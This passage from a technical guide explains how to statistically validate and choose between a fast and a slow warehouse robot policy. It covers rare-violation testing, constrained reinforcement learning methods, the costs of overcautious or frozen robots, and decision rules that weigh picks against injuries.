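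A larger fleet would cover the miles faster, but it can't supply the evidence for the original release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, includes the calculation that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already released them. Data from those cars can confirm that decision or inform the next one.

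The classic papers leave room for some numerical claims. Butler and Finelli reserve the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per 10 million hours. The target of one violation per 100,000 hours is a hundred times less strict, and a company with enough robots and time could test it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on their earlier work and object to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. They argue that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

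### Adding earlier evidence

A Bayesian analysis combines the test with what the company already knew. Littlewood and Strigini describe the earlier belief with two numbers, a and b, and give the probability of t more hours without a failure as:

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

With a = 1, the prior has the same effect as b extra clean hours, and the 95% upper limit becomes 3 / (b + t₀). To claim fewer than 1 violation per 100,000 hours after a 1,000-hour test, the company would need prior evidence equivalent to 299,000 clean hours, so nearly all of the confidence would come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with an example in which an engineer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand.

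Such evidence may come from an earlier version of the slow policy. Suppose that version worked 200,000 hours in similar aisles without a violation. The company might count each old hour as a tenth of a new one, which gives b = 20,000 and a limit of about 1 violation per 7,000 hours. That is 21 times lower than the limit from the test alone, but the improvement depends entirely on the choice of a tenth. The company should choose that fraction and write down its reasons before it sees the new results.

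Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone can measure how similar two pieces of software are, and they are sceptical of arguments from a company's good track record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five safe robots in a row, the sixth would still have a one in seven chance of being unsafe.

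### Simulating rare events

A simulator can run thousands of hours overnight, but in an ordinary simulation the robot spends most of them in empty aisles. Engineers can use importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for that change.

Say a worker has a hand on the shelf during 1 in 1,000 real picks. The engineers simulate 20,000 picks with the slow policy and put a hand there in half of them, 500 times the real frequency. They record 40 violations and count each as 1/500 of a violation, which gives 0.08 violations per 20,000 picks, or 4 per million. At 50 picks an hour, that is 0.2 violations per 1,000 hours. An ordinary simulation would have needed 10 million picks to produce 40 violations.

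The estimate depends on the figure of 1 in 1,000. If workers reach in three times as often, the true rate is three times as high. The simulated camera must also miss hands as often as the real one does, and the simulated worker must move like a person. The method can't find hazards that nobody put into the simulator. If shrink-wrap on a pallet causes errors in the real sensor and the simulator has no shrink-wrap, the estimate leaves out the resulting violations.

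In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that judges whether each run was safe. If that program misses one violation in five, simulating millions more picks won't lower that rate.

Self-driving companies combine simulation with road data. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, predicts the collision rate of a new software release. Waymo uses its cars' actual collisions and near collisions, together with simulations of how such events could have gone. It breaks the prediction down by severity and compares it with a human benchmark. Waymo also reviews how often its engineers discover new kinds of high-injury scenario, which gives a rough indication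 of how many remain unknown. Favarò and colleagues stress that no single method covers all the risks, and they do not publish the targets.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The slow policy has no recorded violations, but it may have come close to some. Each time a person comes near, the engineers could log the margin left beyond the protective separation distance. Suppose that in 1,000 hours the margin fell below 0.3 m on 64 occasions, below 0.2 m on 16 and below 0.1 m on 4. The count falls by a factor of four with each 0.1 m, so the trend suggests about one violation, meaning a margin below zero, in 1,000 hours.

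This gives an estimate of 1 violation per 1,000 hours, whereas the clean record gave only an upper limit. The two are compatible, since a policy with that rate has a 37% chance of no violations in 1,000 hours. However, the last point on the trend is a count of four, so it is as uncertain as the fast policy's count of four violations.

The extrapolation also assumes that small margins and violations have the same cause. That is reasonable if both result from the policy braking a little late. But if the violations come from a laser scanner that occasionally freezes, the margins may look comfortable until the robot hits someone. The engineers should estimate the rate of violations from such faults separately and add it to the extrapolated rate.

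### Comparing policies as results arrive

A team that has seen four violations against none will be tempted to keep testing until the fifth, but deciding when to stop this way makes the usual 5% threshold unreliable. Suppose two policies are equally safe, and the team recalculates the probability after every violation and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. By the twentieth violation, the team has about a 10% chance of having wrongly declared the fast policy worse. Statisticians call this p-hacking, even when it is unintentional.

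Sequential tests are designed to let a team check the results repeatedly as trials come in. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP, which compares two robot policies on tasks that end in success or failure. The team sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the test either stops because there is enough evidence that one policy is better, or continues with another pair. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a decision. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods, with the largest reductions when the two policies had similar success rates.

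A later method, N-SCORE, accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a task completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence total X of 1 and update it after each pair of trials:

X_new = X_old × (1 + ξ·(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the score of the policy the team suspects is better, r₀ is the other policy's score, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier trials. If the first policy is no better, X is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check X as often as it likes and stop when it reaches 20. On records of more than 4,500 trials with real robots and 2,000 in simulation, N-SCORE cut testing by up to 70% compared with fixed-size tests, and by up to 50% compared with sequential tests that record only success or failure.

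The savings would be smaller for the company's problem. If each hour scores 1 when it is free of violations and 0 otherwise, both policies score 1 in nearly every hour, which leaves X unchanged. Each hour with a violation by the fast policy can at most double X, so four such hours can raise it to only 16, still short of 20. A sequential test removes the penalty for looking early, but it doesn't add to the limited evidence that four violations provide.

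The company could instead score each hour by its smallest safety margin, which varies even when nothing goes wrong. This would give a result sooner, but the result wouldn't be a violation rate. A policy with comfortable margins on average may still have more violations than one whose margins are always fairly small.

Teams often have more than two candidates. Five policies make ten pairs, and the traditional correction divides a 5% error allowance into 0.5% for each pair, which requires much more testing. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reuses the allowance. When the method settles one pair, it passes that pair's share to the pairs still undecided, and it directs new trials to the policies where they will help most. It can also start from a ranking produced in simulation. If that ranking is wrong, testing takes longer, but the probability of a wrong final ranking stays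 within the same limit. In experiments, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than other methods with the same guarantee.

These methods rank policies by average score. Even if the ranking is correct, the company still needs the upper limit on the safer policy's rate of unsafe actions to judge whether that policy is safe enough.

### What can break the estimate

All of these calculations assume that the test hours resemble the working hours. In machine learning, a difference between the two is called distribution shift. Suppose a person was near the robot for 5% of the test and will be near it for 15% of a working day. If violations rise in proportion, the fast policy's estimate goes from 4 to 12 per 1,000 hours and the slow policy's upper limit from 3 to 9. The company can correct for this difference by counting only the hours with someone nearby, but the slow policy then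 has 50 hours without a violation instead of 1,000. Differences in lighting, floor surface or packaging are harder to correct for. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

Workers also adapt to the robot. They may start to step in front of it or reach past its arm once they learn that it always stops under the slow policy, and they may keep clear of it under the fast one. Either habit would change the violation rate even if the software stayed the same. The company should plot violations and close passes by week. If they rise as workers get used to the robot, the last weeks of the trial are a better guide to the coming year than the average over the whole trial.

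If the engineers retrain the fast policy to remove the cause of its four violations, they can't drop those violations from the record and still count the 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that engineers gain confidence in a fix by running the new version for a long time without a failure. The problem is worse for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. The cautious choice is to restart the count at zero. Waymo does reuse data from earlier releases if that data is still relevant to the new release's behaviour, and according to Favarò and colleagues, how much it relies on that data may depend on how much has changed.

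Choosing the best of several test results has a similar effect to stopping early. If ten policies all have a true rate of 1 violation per 1,000 hours, each has a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-hour test with no violations, and the chance that at least one does so is 99%. If the company picked the slow policy out of ten candidates because it had no violations, the limit of 3 per 1,000 hours no longer has its 95% guarantee. The company can fix this by testing the chosen policy again and counting only the new hours.

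Finally, violations may cluster. The Poisson formula treats them as independent, but a dirty sensor or a badly lit aisle can cause several in an afternoon. If all four of the fast policy's violations had a single cause, the test contains only one independent event. The 95% range would then be 0.03 to 5.6 clusters per 1,000 hours, or 0.1 to 22 violations at four per cluster. The test would also give little evidence that the slow policy is safer, because even if the two policies were equally safe, a single cluster would occur on the fast one with probability 1/2. The four violations involved different movements, which suggests separate causes, but the engineers should still check whether they share a date, a robot or an aisle.

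## Find out what the slow policy costs and whether it must be slow

If better training could produce a policy as safe as the slow one but faster, the fast policy's advantage of $400,000 a year would shrink, and the company would be choosing between two poor options. Slowness can also hurt people, such as when a stopped machine blocks an exit. The company should look into both issues before weighing speed against safety.

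### Setting a limit on safety cost

Researchers usually describe safe training as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a task. At each step the robot is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a safety cost and a limit on it. Training then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

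maximise E[Σ γᵗ·r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t is the reward at step t, c_t is the safety cost at that step, d is the limit, and E means the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count a little less. Ray and colleagues leave it out and add up the rewards and costs over an episode of 1,000 steps.

Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still have terrible episodes. If each unsafe step counts as 1 and the limit is an average of 25 per episode, a policy could meet the limit by completing 39 episodes without a violation and behaving unsafely at all 1,000 steps of the fortieth.

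*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a version in which a task has several safety costs, each with its own limit. That version would suit the company's separate limit of zero for serious violations.

### Why training ends up unsafe or overcautious

The most common approach, the Lagrangian method, turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. The algorithm maximises the reward minus λ times the safety cost, so λ is in effect a price on violations. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the policy's average safety cost C with the limit and updates the price:

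λ_new = max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The constant η determines how quickly the penalty changes.

The penalty weight lags behind the policy's behavior. Suppose the limit on safety cost is 25, the step size η is 0.02 and the weight starts at zero. If the early policy has a safety cost of 75, the weight rises by 1 each round and reaches 10 after ten rounds. The policy then turns cautious and its safety cost drops to 15. The weight now falls by only 0.2 a round, so it takes 50 rounds to return to zero, and the policy is overcautious for much of that time. A policy saved during the first ten rounds is fast and unsafe, while one saved shortly afterwards is slow, so a slow policy and a fast one may be two snapshots of the same training run.

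Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe this lag as a well-known fault of Lagrangian methods. Their method adds a correction as soon as the policy exceeds the limit and removes it once the policy is back within the limit. The correction grows with the excess but is smaller where the safety cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy, which helps prevent overshooting. On navigation and walking benchmarks, CSPO got back within the limit faster than comparable methods and earned more reward while staying within it.

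Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a 2017 method, aims to stay within the limit at every step. Among the policies close to the current one that meet the limit, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes the step that cuts the safety cost most.

That recovery step can trap a robot, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) prove with a small abstract example in *SB-TRPO*. Applied to the picking robot, the example means that the robot has to reach into the shelf to earn any reward, but a clumsy reach causes a violation. The robot could learn to reach well, but it reaches less often instead because that cuts the safety cost fastest. In the paper's example, a policy that starts with a 30% chance of taking the rewarding route can never earn more than 30% of the best possible reward.

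CPO can also produce an unsafe policy. It predicts how each training update will change the safety cost, and Ray and colleagues blame errors in those predictions for CPO exceeding the cost limit in nearly all their tasks.

### Zero and positive limits

Ray and colleagues used the limit of 25 mentioned earlier, and it remains common in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to their Safety Gym benchmark. In a 1,000-step episode, this limit allows unsafe behaviour 2.5% of the time. A picking robot that exactly met it would behave unsafely for 90 seconds of every hour.

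A positive limit makes sense for some quantities. Wagner and colleagues mention wear and battery use, where a little more or less does not matter much. They argue that a positive limit makes no sense for collisions with people, because even one is unacceptable, and that the figure of 25 is a training setting presented as a safety requirement.

A zero limit on the average safety cost also rules out the rare violations that a positive limit would allow. Safety costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have zero probability. But a zero limit breaks the Lagrangian method. The safety cost can't fall below the limit, so the multiplier that weights it can never decrease. If the multiplier starts too low, the policy can remain unsafe for a long time, and if it climbs too high, the policy stays overcautious permanently.

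### How much reward safety took in experiments

The 2019 Safety Gym results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the lost reward depends on the task. The Lagrangian method described earlier kept 24% of the unconstrained reward. A second Lagrangian method kept 33% and cut the safety cost above the limit to 1.8% of its unconstrained level. CPO kept 78% of the reward but cut that excess only to 59%. The two Lagrangian methods kept 35% and 51% of the reward on the less cluttered half of the tasks, but only 13% and 15% on the more cluttered half. The second method kept 57% with the simplest robot and 5% with a four-legged one, which had to learn to walk as well as avoid hazards. All of these results came from simulation, with three training runs per task.

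Wagner and colleagues tested a safety-cost limit of zero. Their method, SB-TRPO, sets a looser requirement for each training step than CPO does. It calculates the largest cut in safety cost that a small step could achieve, requires 75% of that cut, and improves the reward as far as this requirement allows. They prove that an idealised version eventually reaches zero safety cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost, provided the task has a finite number of states and actions and a zero-cost policy exists.

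They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven simulated Safety Gymnasium tasks, training each method five times per task. The table gives results for five of the tasks. The first number is the average reward when unsafe episodes count as zero, and its units differ between tasks. The percentage is the share of episodes without any violation.

| Simulated task | SB-TRPO | Lagrangian method | CPO |
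|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving round a circle | 7.5, 99% | 11, 81% | 0.96, 99% |
| Hopping robot with a speed limit | 860, 100% | 72, 60% | 880, 100% |
| Swimming robot with a speed limit | 48, 98% | 1.3, 33% | −3.8, 99% |
| Car driving to a goal past hazards | 1.4, 66% | 0.23, 75% | −0.73, 82% |
| Car pushing a box past hazards | 0.38, 71% | −0.19, 89% | −1.3, 93% |

The circle task is the most useful for the company. CPO and SB-TRPO were equally safe, but CPO earned only 13% as much reward. Videos showed the CPO car shuffling back and forth near the centre, because it had never properly learned that driving round the circle earned reward. Its low reward came from poor training, but anyone who looked only at its safety record and reward would have blamed the safety requirement.

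The last two rows are less encouraging, because the methods with more safe episodes earned almost no reward or negative reward, and no method came close to perfect safety. On a similar goal task with a simpler robot, Wagner and colleagues made a variant of SB-TRPO more cautious. The share of safe episodes rose from 51% to 69%, and the reward fell from 5.0 to 1.7. They had no unconstrained robot for comparison, so their results don't show the total reward lost to safety.

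Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the other methods a limit of 15 instead of zero, and the policies generally used all of it. On the swimming task, CPO's share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%. They conclude that the looser limit added little reward on the easier tasks, but in their results CPO's reward on the circle task rose from 0.96 to 8.3, while its share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%. SB-TRPO earned nearly as much there with almost no unsafe episodes, so using a better method helped more than loosening the limit.

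Even 99% of episodes without a violation is a low standard for a machine that works near people. If each episode lasted a minute, a violation would occur about every 100 minutes. The fast policy, which the company considers the unsafe one, had one every 250 hours.

### Results for robots that follow instructions

More recent work applies these ideas to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. An earlier method, SafeVLA, trains them with a Lagrangian penalty. Tayal and Nambi (2026) object in *ShieldVLA* that such a penalty affects training in every situation, including those where the robot is in no danger, and so makes the whole policy too cautious.

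The alternative, ShieldVLA, first estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. For example, a robot driving at 1.5 m/s towards a shelf half a metre away is already unsafe, even though it hasn't hit anything, because no action can stop it in time. The algorithm trains the policy only for reward where safety is still achievable, and only for safety everywhere else. Across five benchmarks in navigation and object handling, its safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

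Since both safety and performance improved, the older method was giving up performance without gaining safety. But 43% of the safety cost remained. The newer method also learns what is dangerous from a second AI model that grades camera images for things like nearby obstacles, fragile objects and dangerous equipment, so it can miss any danger that the grader misses.

*SafeDojo* (2026), from a group led by Peking University, is one of the few studies that include a real robot. It trains the policy inside a learned video simulator, which predicts what the camera would see after each movement, so the robot doesn't have to collide with anything to learn. In a standard simulation of a robot arm working among obstacles, the share of tasks completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. The arm also needed the fewest steps on average, so it was both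 safer and quicker. With obstacles in places it had not trained on, the policy did only about as well as the best alternative that didn't use a video simulator.

On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo had the best average success rate across five tasks, whether or not collisions counted as failures. It needed 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no examples of unsafe behaviour by the real arm. However, five tasks with fixed obstacles are very different from working in an aisle full of people.

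### When to retrain before choosing

Whether a safe policy has to be slow depends on the safety constraint. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* predicts that its method will help most when the robot can see a hazard coming and go round it, and less when safety directly conflicts with the reward. If a robot is rewarded for speed and the constraint is a speed limit, no training method can remove the trade-off. But if the constraint is to keep away from people, a well-trained robot can still move quickly when nobody is nearby.

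The picking robot is mostly in the second situation. Suppose, as before, that someone was near the robot for 5% of the test, or 50 of the 1,000 hours. If the robot had stood still for those 50 hours and run the fast policy for the other 950, it would have made 57,000 picks, or 57 an hour, compared with 50 an hour under the slow policy. Most of the slow policy's delay must therefore come from moving cautiously in empty aisles, where there is nobody to protect.

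The estimate of 57 picks an hour assumes that the robot detects people early enough to stop, and that a stationary robot doesn't keep them in the aisle longer. It also depends on how busy the aisles are. If someone is nearby 15% of the time, the same calculation gives 51, although the slow policy would probably also make fewer than 50 in aisles that busy.

The engineers can check this by splitting the slow policy's log into time with and without a person nearby and comparing its speed with the fast policy's in each. If the slow policy is slower in both, the company should retrain before it chooses. It should also retrain if the team has tried only one method or one setting of the penalty. Even repeating the same training from a different random starting point may help. The Lagrangian method's 60% on the hopping task had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across runs, which suggests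 some runs were almost always safe and others almost never.

A policy that reached 57 picks an hour would recover $280,000 of the $400,000. If the slow policy is good enough to run in the meantime, each month of retraining costs about $33,000 in picks that the fast policy would have made. The new policy will need its own test, for the reasons in the previous section, and ten robots can complete another 1,000 hours of testing by running for 100 hours each.

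The company can stop retraining when several methods, each run several times, produce about the same speed at the same level of safety. That is good evidence that safety in those aisles requires the remaining loss of speed. The company may still be able to recover some speed by restricting the fast policy during operation, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding such safeguards to their own method anyway.

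### What the lost picks cost

The company can also make up for a slow policy by buying more robots. At 50 picks an hour, 120 robots do the work of 100 robots at 60. If an extra robot costs less than $20,000 a year to own and run, 20 of them cost less than the $400,000 of lost picks, and the slow policy costs the company only that lower amount.

But the larger fleet would work 480,000 hours a year instead of 400,000, which raises the upper limit on the slow policy's violations from 1,200 to 1,440 a year. For a company that has to deliver a fixed number of picks, violations per pick are a fairer measure than violations per hour. The fast policy had 67 violations per million picks, with a 95% range of 18 to 170, while the slow policy had none, with an upper limit of 60. The slow policy still looks better by this measure, but by a little less than it does per hour.

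### When a cautious robot causes harm

A robot that avoids every risk may stop moving. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A typical navigation program predicted where each pedestrian might go and looked for a path that avoided all those places. In a dense crowd the predictions covered the whole floor, so the program found no safe path and the robot stopped or made pointless evasive moves.

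Trautman and Krause pointed out that people get through crowds by making room for one another, and that a robot that ignores this will find every path blocked, even with better predictions of each person. They instead predicted the movements of the robot and the pedestrians together.

Trautman, Ma, Murray and Krause later tested the idea in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), with 488 runs in a university cafeteria. A planner that didn't expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. So ignoring cooperation made the robot less safe as well as less useful. The risk in relying on cooperation is that some people won't step aside, perhaps because they are carrying a box and can't see the robot.

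Stopping can be dangerous on public roads too. In August 2023 about ten driverless Cruise taxis stalled in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Later that month the city's fire department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who died. Cruise disputed this and said the ambulance had room to pass. It is harder to attribute an injury to a stopped vehicle than to a collision, which leaves obvious evidence, because the effect of a delay depends on what would have happened without it.

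In a more recent case, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that they had to wait for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo now has a separate release criterion for impeded progress, so a software version can't pass just by making the cars move less.

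The same thing could happen in the warehouse. If each robot asks a supervisor for help once every 50 hours, a fleet of 100 produces two requests an hour, which one person can easily handle. If the lights fail and all 100 ask at once, and each request takes three minutes, the last robot waits five hours. Some of the stopped robots may be blocking fire exits. The test should therefore record how often the slow policy stops, for how long, and where.

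Workers may also be tempted to bypass the safety devices on a machine that keeps stopping. In 2006 HVBG, then the federation of German industrial accident insurers, published a survey estimating that about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed permanently or some of the time. Workers mostly do this to get the job done. A picker whom a robot holds up several times an hour may tape over a scanner or learn which part of the shelf it doesn't cover.

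A few such workarounds could cancel out the slow policy's advantage. Suppose workers disable the scanner on 5% of the robots, and those robots then have 80 violations per 1,000 hours. Even if the other robots have none, the fleet averages 4 per 1,000 hours, the same as the fast policy in its test. The company should ask pickers what annoys them about the robot, check the scanners for tampering and find out which stops were unnecessary.

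Finally, a slower robot leaves more work for people, and lifting and reaching injure people too. The 4 million picks a year that the slow policy doesn't make would take people about 53,000 hours at 75 picks an hour, which is the work of 27 full-time pickers. In recent years, American warehouse employers have recorded four to six injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so these 27 people would have one or two injuries a year.

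However, most of those would be strains and sprains, while the fast policy's expected 0.8 serious injuries are things like crushed fingers and facial fractures. About 3% of the pickers would have to suffer an injury that serious every year for manual picking to be as dangerous as the fast policy. This seems unlikely, and the company can check this against its own records.

### The case for releasing early

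The best-known argument that excessive caution causes deaths concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves made it in a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*. They compared a rule that allows the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with rules that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer, using hundreds of simulated futures that varied in how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved.

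The early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term. In many cases the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives.

If human drivers kill 37,000 people a year and cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of the driving, 370 more people die for each year the cars are delayed. Kalra and Groves got larger numbers because they assumed that the cars would spread over decades and improve along the way, partly by learning from experience on the road. An early start then also brings the much safer later cars sooner.

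This result depends on several assumptions. The cars must be safer at release than the drivers they replace, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating this could take billions of miles of driving. The cars must also replace human driving instead of adding trips, and they must keep improving after release. Finally, an early series of fatal crashes must not turn the public or regulators against the technology, since a ban could lead to more deaths than the early release prevented.

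The argument applies poorly to the picking robot, mainly because the company has a slow policy that is ready to use and probably safer than the fast one. Kalra and Groves compared an imperfect machine with a more dangerous human driver, so waiting left people exposed to the greater danger. Choosing the slow policy costs up to $400,000 a year in lost picks, and the manual work it leaves for people probably causes fewer serious injuries than the fast policy would.

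The company can learn from experience without the fast policy, because a slow fleet also collects 400,000 hours of data a year about how people behave in the aisles. The engineers can use that data to train the next version.

The argument for the faster policy would be stronger for a robot whose speed protects people. If a hospital robot carries blood to an operating theatre, a delay of several minutes may be more dangerous than a slightly higher chance of bumping into someone in the corridor. A company in that position should estimate the injuries caused by delay in the same way as those caused by violations, with a rate, a severity and a range for each.

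## Choose a decision rule

The company now has a violation rate, a likely severity and a dollar value for the extra picks, and it needs a rule for using them to choose a policy. The five rules below can lead to different choices from the same test record, mainly because they treat rare harm differently.

### Expected value

The simplest rule puts a price on each violation, subtracts the cost of the violations from the value of the picks, and takes the policy with the higher total. Suppose the fast policy earns G more than the slow one per 1,000 hours. If it has λ_f violations in that time and the slow policy has λ_s, the fast policy wins when

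G > p·(λ_f − λ_s)

where p is the price of one violation.

In 1,000 hours, the fast policy makes 10,000 extra picks, worth $1,000, and has 4 violations. If the slow policy's true violation rate is zero, the two policies break even at a cost of $250 per violation. One violation in 2,000 causes a serious injury, so $250 per violation equals $500,000 per serious injury. The company puts the cost of a serious injury at $1.5 million, three times the break-even figure, so it should choose the slow policy.

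However, the slow policy's true rate could be as high as 3 per 1,000 hours, and the answer changes with it:

| Slow policy's true rate per 1,000 hours | Extra violations by the fast policy | Break-even price per violation | Break-even price per serious injury | Better policy at $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | $250 | $500,000 | Slow |
| 1 | 3 | $333 | $667,000 | Slow |
| 2 | 2 | $500 | $1 million | Slow |
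| 3 | 1 | $1,000 | $2 million | Fast |

The fast policy becomes the better choice if the slow policy's true rate is above about 2.7 violations per 1,000 hours. A policy with that rate would have only a 7% chance of completing a 1,000-hour test without a violation, so the last row is a pessimistic case for the slow policy. An expected-value calculation should also use the average of the plausible rates rather than the highest. If the company treated all rates as equally likely before the test, the averages after it would be 1 violation per 1,000 hours for the slow policy and 5 for the fast one. The difference is still 4, so the break-even price is still $250.

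The conclusion also depends on the figure of 1 serious injury per 2,000 violations. If the true rate is 1 in 6,000, the fast policy breaks even.

Choosing a policy by expected value means trading picks against injuries at a fixed rate, regardless of who is hurt or who gets the money. A training penalty does the same, even if nobody on the team thinks of it as a price. Suppose a policy earns one point per pick and loses 1,000 points per violation. If a pick is worth $0.10, the team has priced a violation at $100. If one violation in 2,000 causes a serious injury, it has priced a serious injury at $200,000. The team should do this conversion before training, since it might not be willing to defend that figure.

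Any finite penalty will also let some unsafe policies through. The fast policy gains $1 an hour, so at 4 violations per 1,000 hours a penalty above $250 rules it out. The penalty needed grows without limit as violations become rarer, exceeding $250,000 at 4 per million hours and $250 million at 4 per billion. A team that wants to rule out a type of injury altogether therefore can't do it with a finite penalty alone. Someone who accepts expected value will see nothing wrong with this, because a policy that rarely hurts anyone may be worth having.

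Delay has a similar effect, because training algorithms discount the future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an unsafe action that is certain to lead to an unsafe state within H steps, where the robot then stays and pays a penalty C at every step. Safe actions always score higher if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 0.1 if the harm comes within 10 steps and about 151 if it can take 500. At 20 decisions a second, 500 steps is 25 seconds.

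*ROSARL* (2023) looks for a penalty large enough to make the best policy minimise the chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. That penalty depends on how much control the robot has over its surroundings and how long it takes to move between places. A team that moves the robot to a new warehouse would therefore have to recalculate the penalty.

### Constraint first

The company can set a limit on the violation rate and choose the fastest policy within it, which avoids having to put a monetary value on injuries.

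If the limit is 5 violations per 1,000 hours, both recorded rates pass and the company deploys the fast policy. If the limit is 1, only the slow policy passes. If the company requires the upper end of the 95% range to be below the limit, only the slow policy passes at a limit of 5, and neither passes at a limit of 1. The upper end is the better test because an unsafe policy can have a low recorded rate by chance in a short trial. A policy with a true rate of 4 violations per 1,000 hours has a 67% chance of recording none in 100 hours.

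Ray and colleagues favour constraints partly because they expect the same constraint to work across tasks. A limit on striking people applies whether the robot picks stock or packs boxes, but a penalty weighed against the value of a pick needs resetting for each job.

With a limit on violations, the company can also choose a compromise that it would not choose at any price per violation. Suppose a third policy makes 54 picks an hour and commits 2 violations per 1,000 hours. It beats the slow policy only if a violation costs less than $200, and it beats the fast policy only if a violation costs more than $300. No price satisfies both conditions, but the company would choose this policy under a limit of 2 violations per 1,000 hours. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes missing such compromises as a known weakness of weighted sums.

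The company has to apply the limit before it compares anything else. Teams often shortlist policies on performance and check the shortlist for safety afterwards. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that an unsafe policy can beat the best safe one on every performance measure. If the fast policy is also easier on the battery, a shortlist based on speed and battery use would drop the slow policy before anyone looked at its safety record.

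The weak point of this rule is the limit, which Ray and colleagues describe as a number that a person selects. The company needs a reason for its choice, and could get one by working backwards from injuries. If it decides that the fleet may cause at most one serious injury in ten years, that allows 200 violations a year, or 0.5 per 1,000 hours. Proving such a rate takes 6,000 hours without a violation, so neither policy qualifies yet. The company still has to defend one injury in ten years, but workers and managers can debate that figure far more easily than a training setting.

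A limit on average safety cost can also hide how often a policy exceeds its budget and by how much. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared two methods on simulated running robots that had to discover a hidden speed limit. They multiplied the share of runs that went over budget by the average overrun:

| Robot and method | Runs over budget | Average overrun | Average excess over all runs |
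|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| Four-legged, A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | about 2.2 |
| Two-legged, Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| Two-legged, A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | about 2.0 |

On the four-legged robot, A-Lag exceeded its cost limit about half as often as Safe AD but by twice as much, so the average excess was the same. On the two-legged robot, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD but exceeded its limit more often. The company should limit both how often violations occur and how large they are.

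### Chance constraint

A chance constraint limits the probability of at least one violation in a given period. If violations occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, that probability over T hours is 1 − e^(−λT). For one robot in an 8-hour shift, the fast policy's probability is about 3.1%, and the slow policy's upper bound is about 2.4%.

A limit of 3% would barely separate the two policies. The fast policy's 95% range runs from 0.9% to 7.8%, so its true probability could be well below the slow policy's upper bound. If the company picked 3% after seeing these figures, it would be choosing the slow policy indirectly.

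The length of the period and the number of robots matter as much as the limit. Under the fast policy, one robot has about a 3% probability of committing a violation in an 8-hour shift. When 100 robots work that shift, the probability that at least one commits a violation is 96% under the fast policy and up to 91% under the slow one. A manager who sees only the 3% figure would therefore get a very different impression of the fast policy than a worker who shares the floor with the whole fleet.

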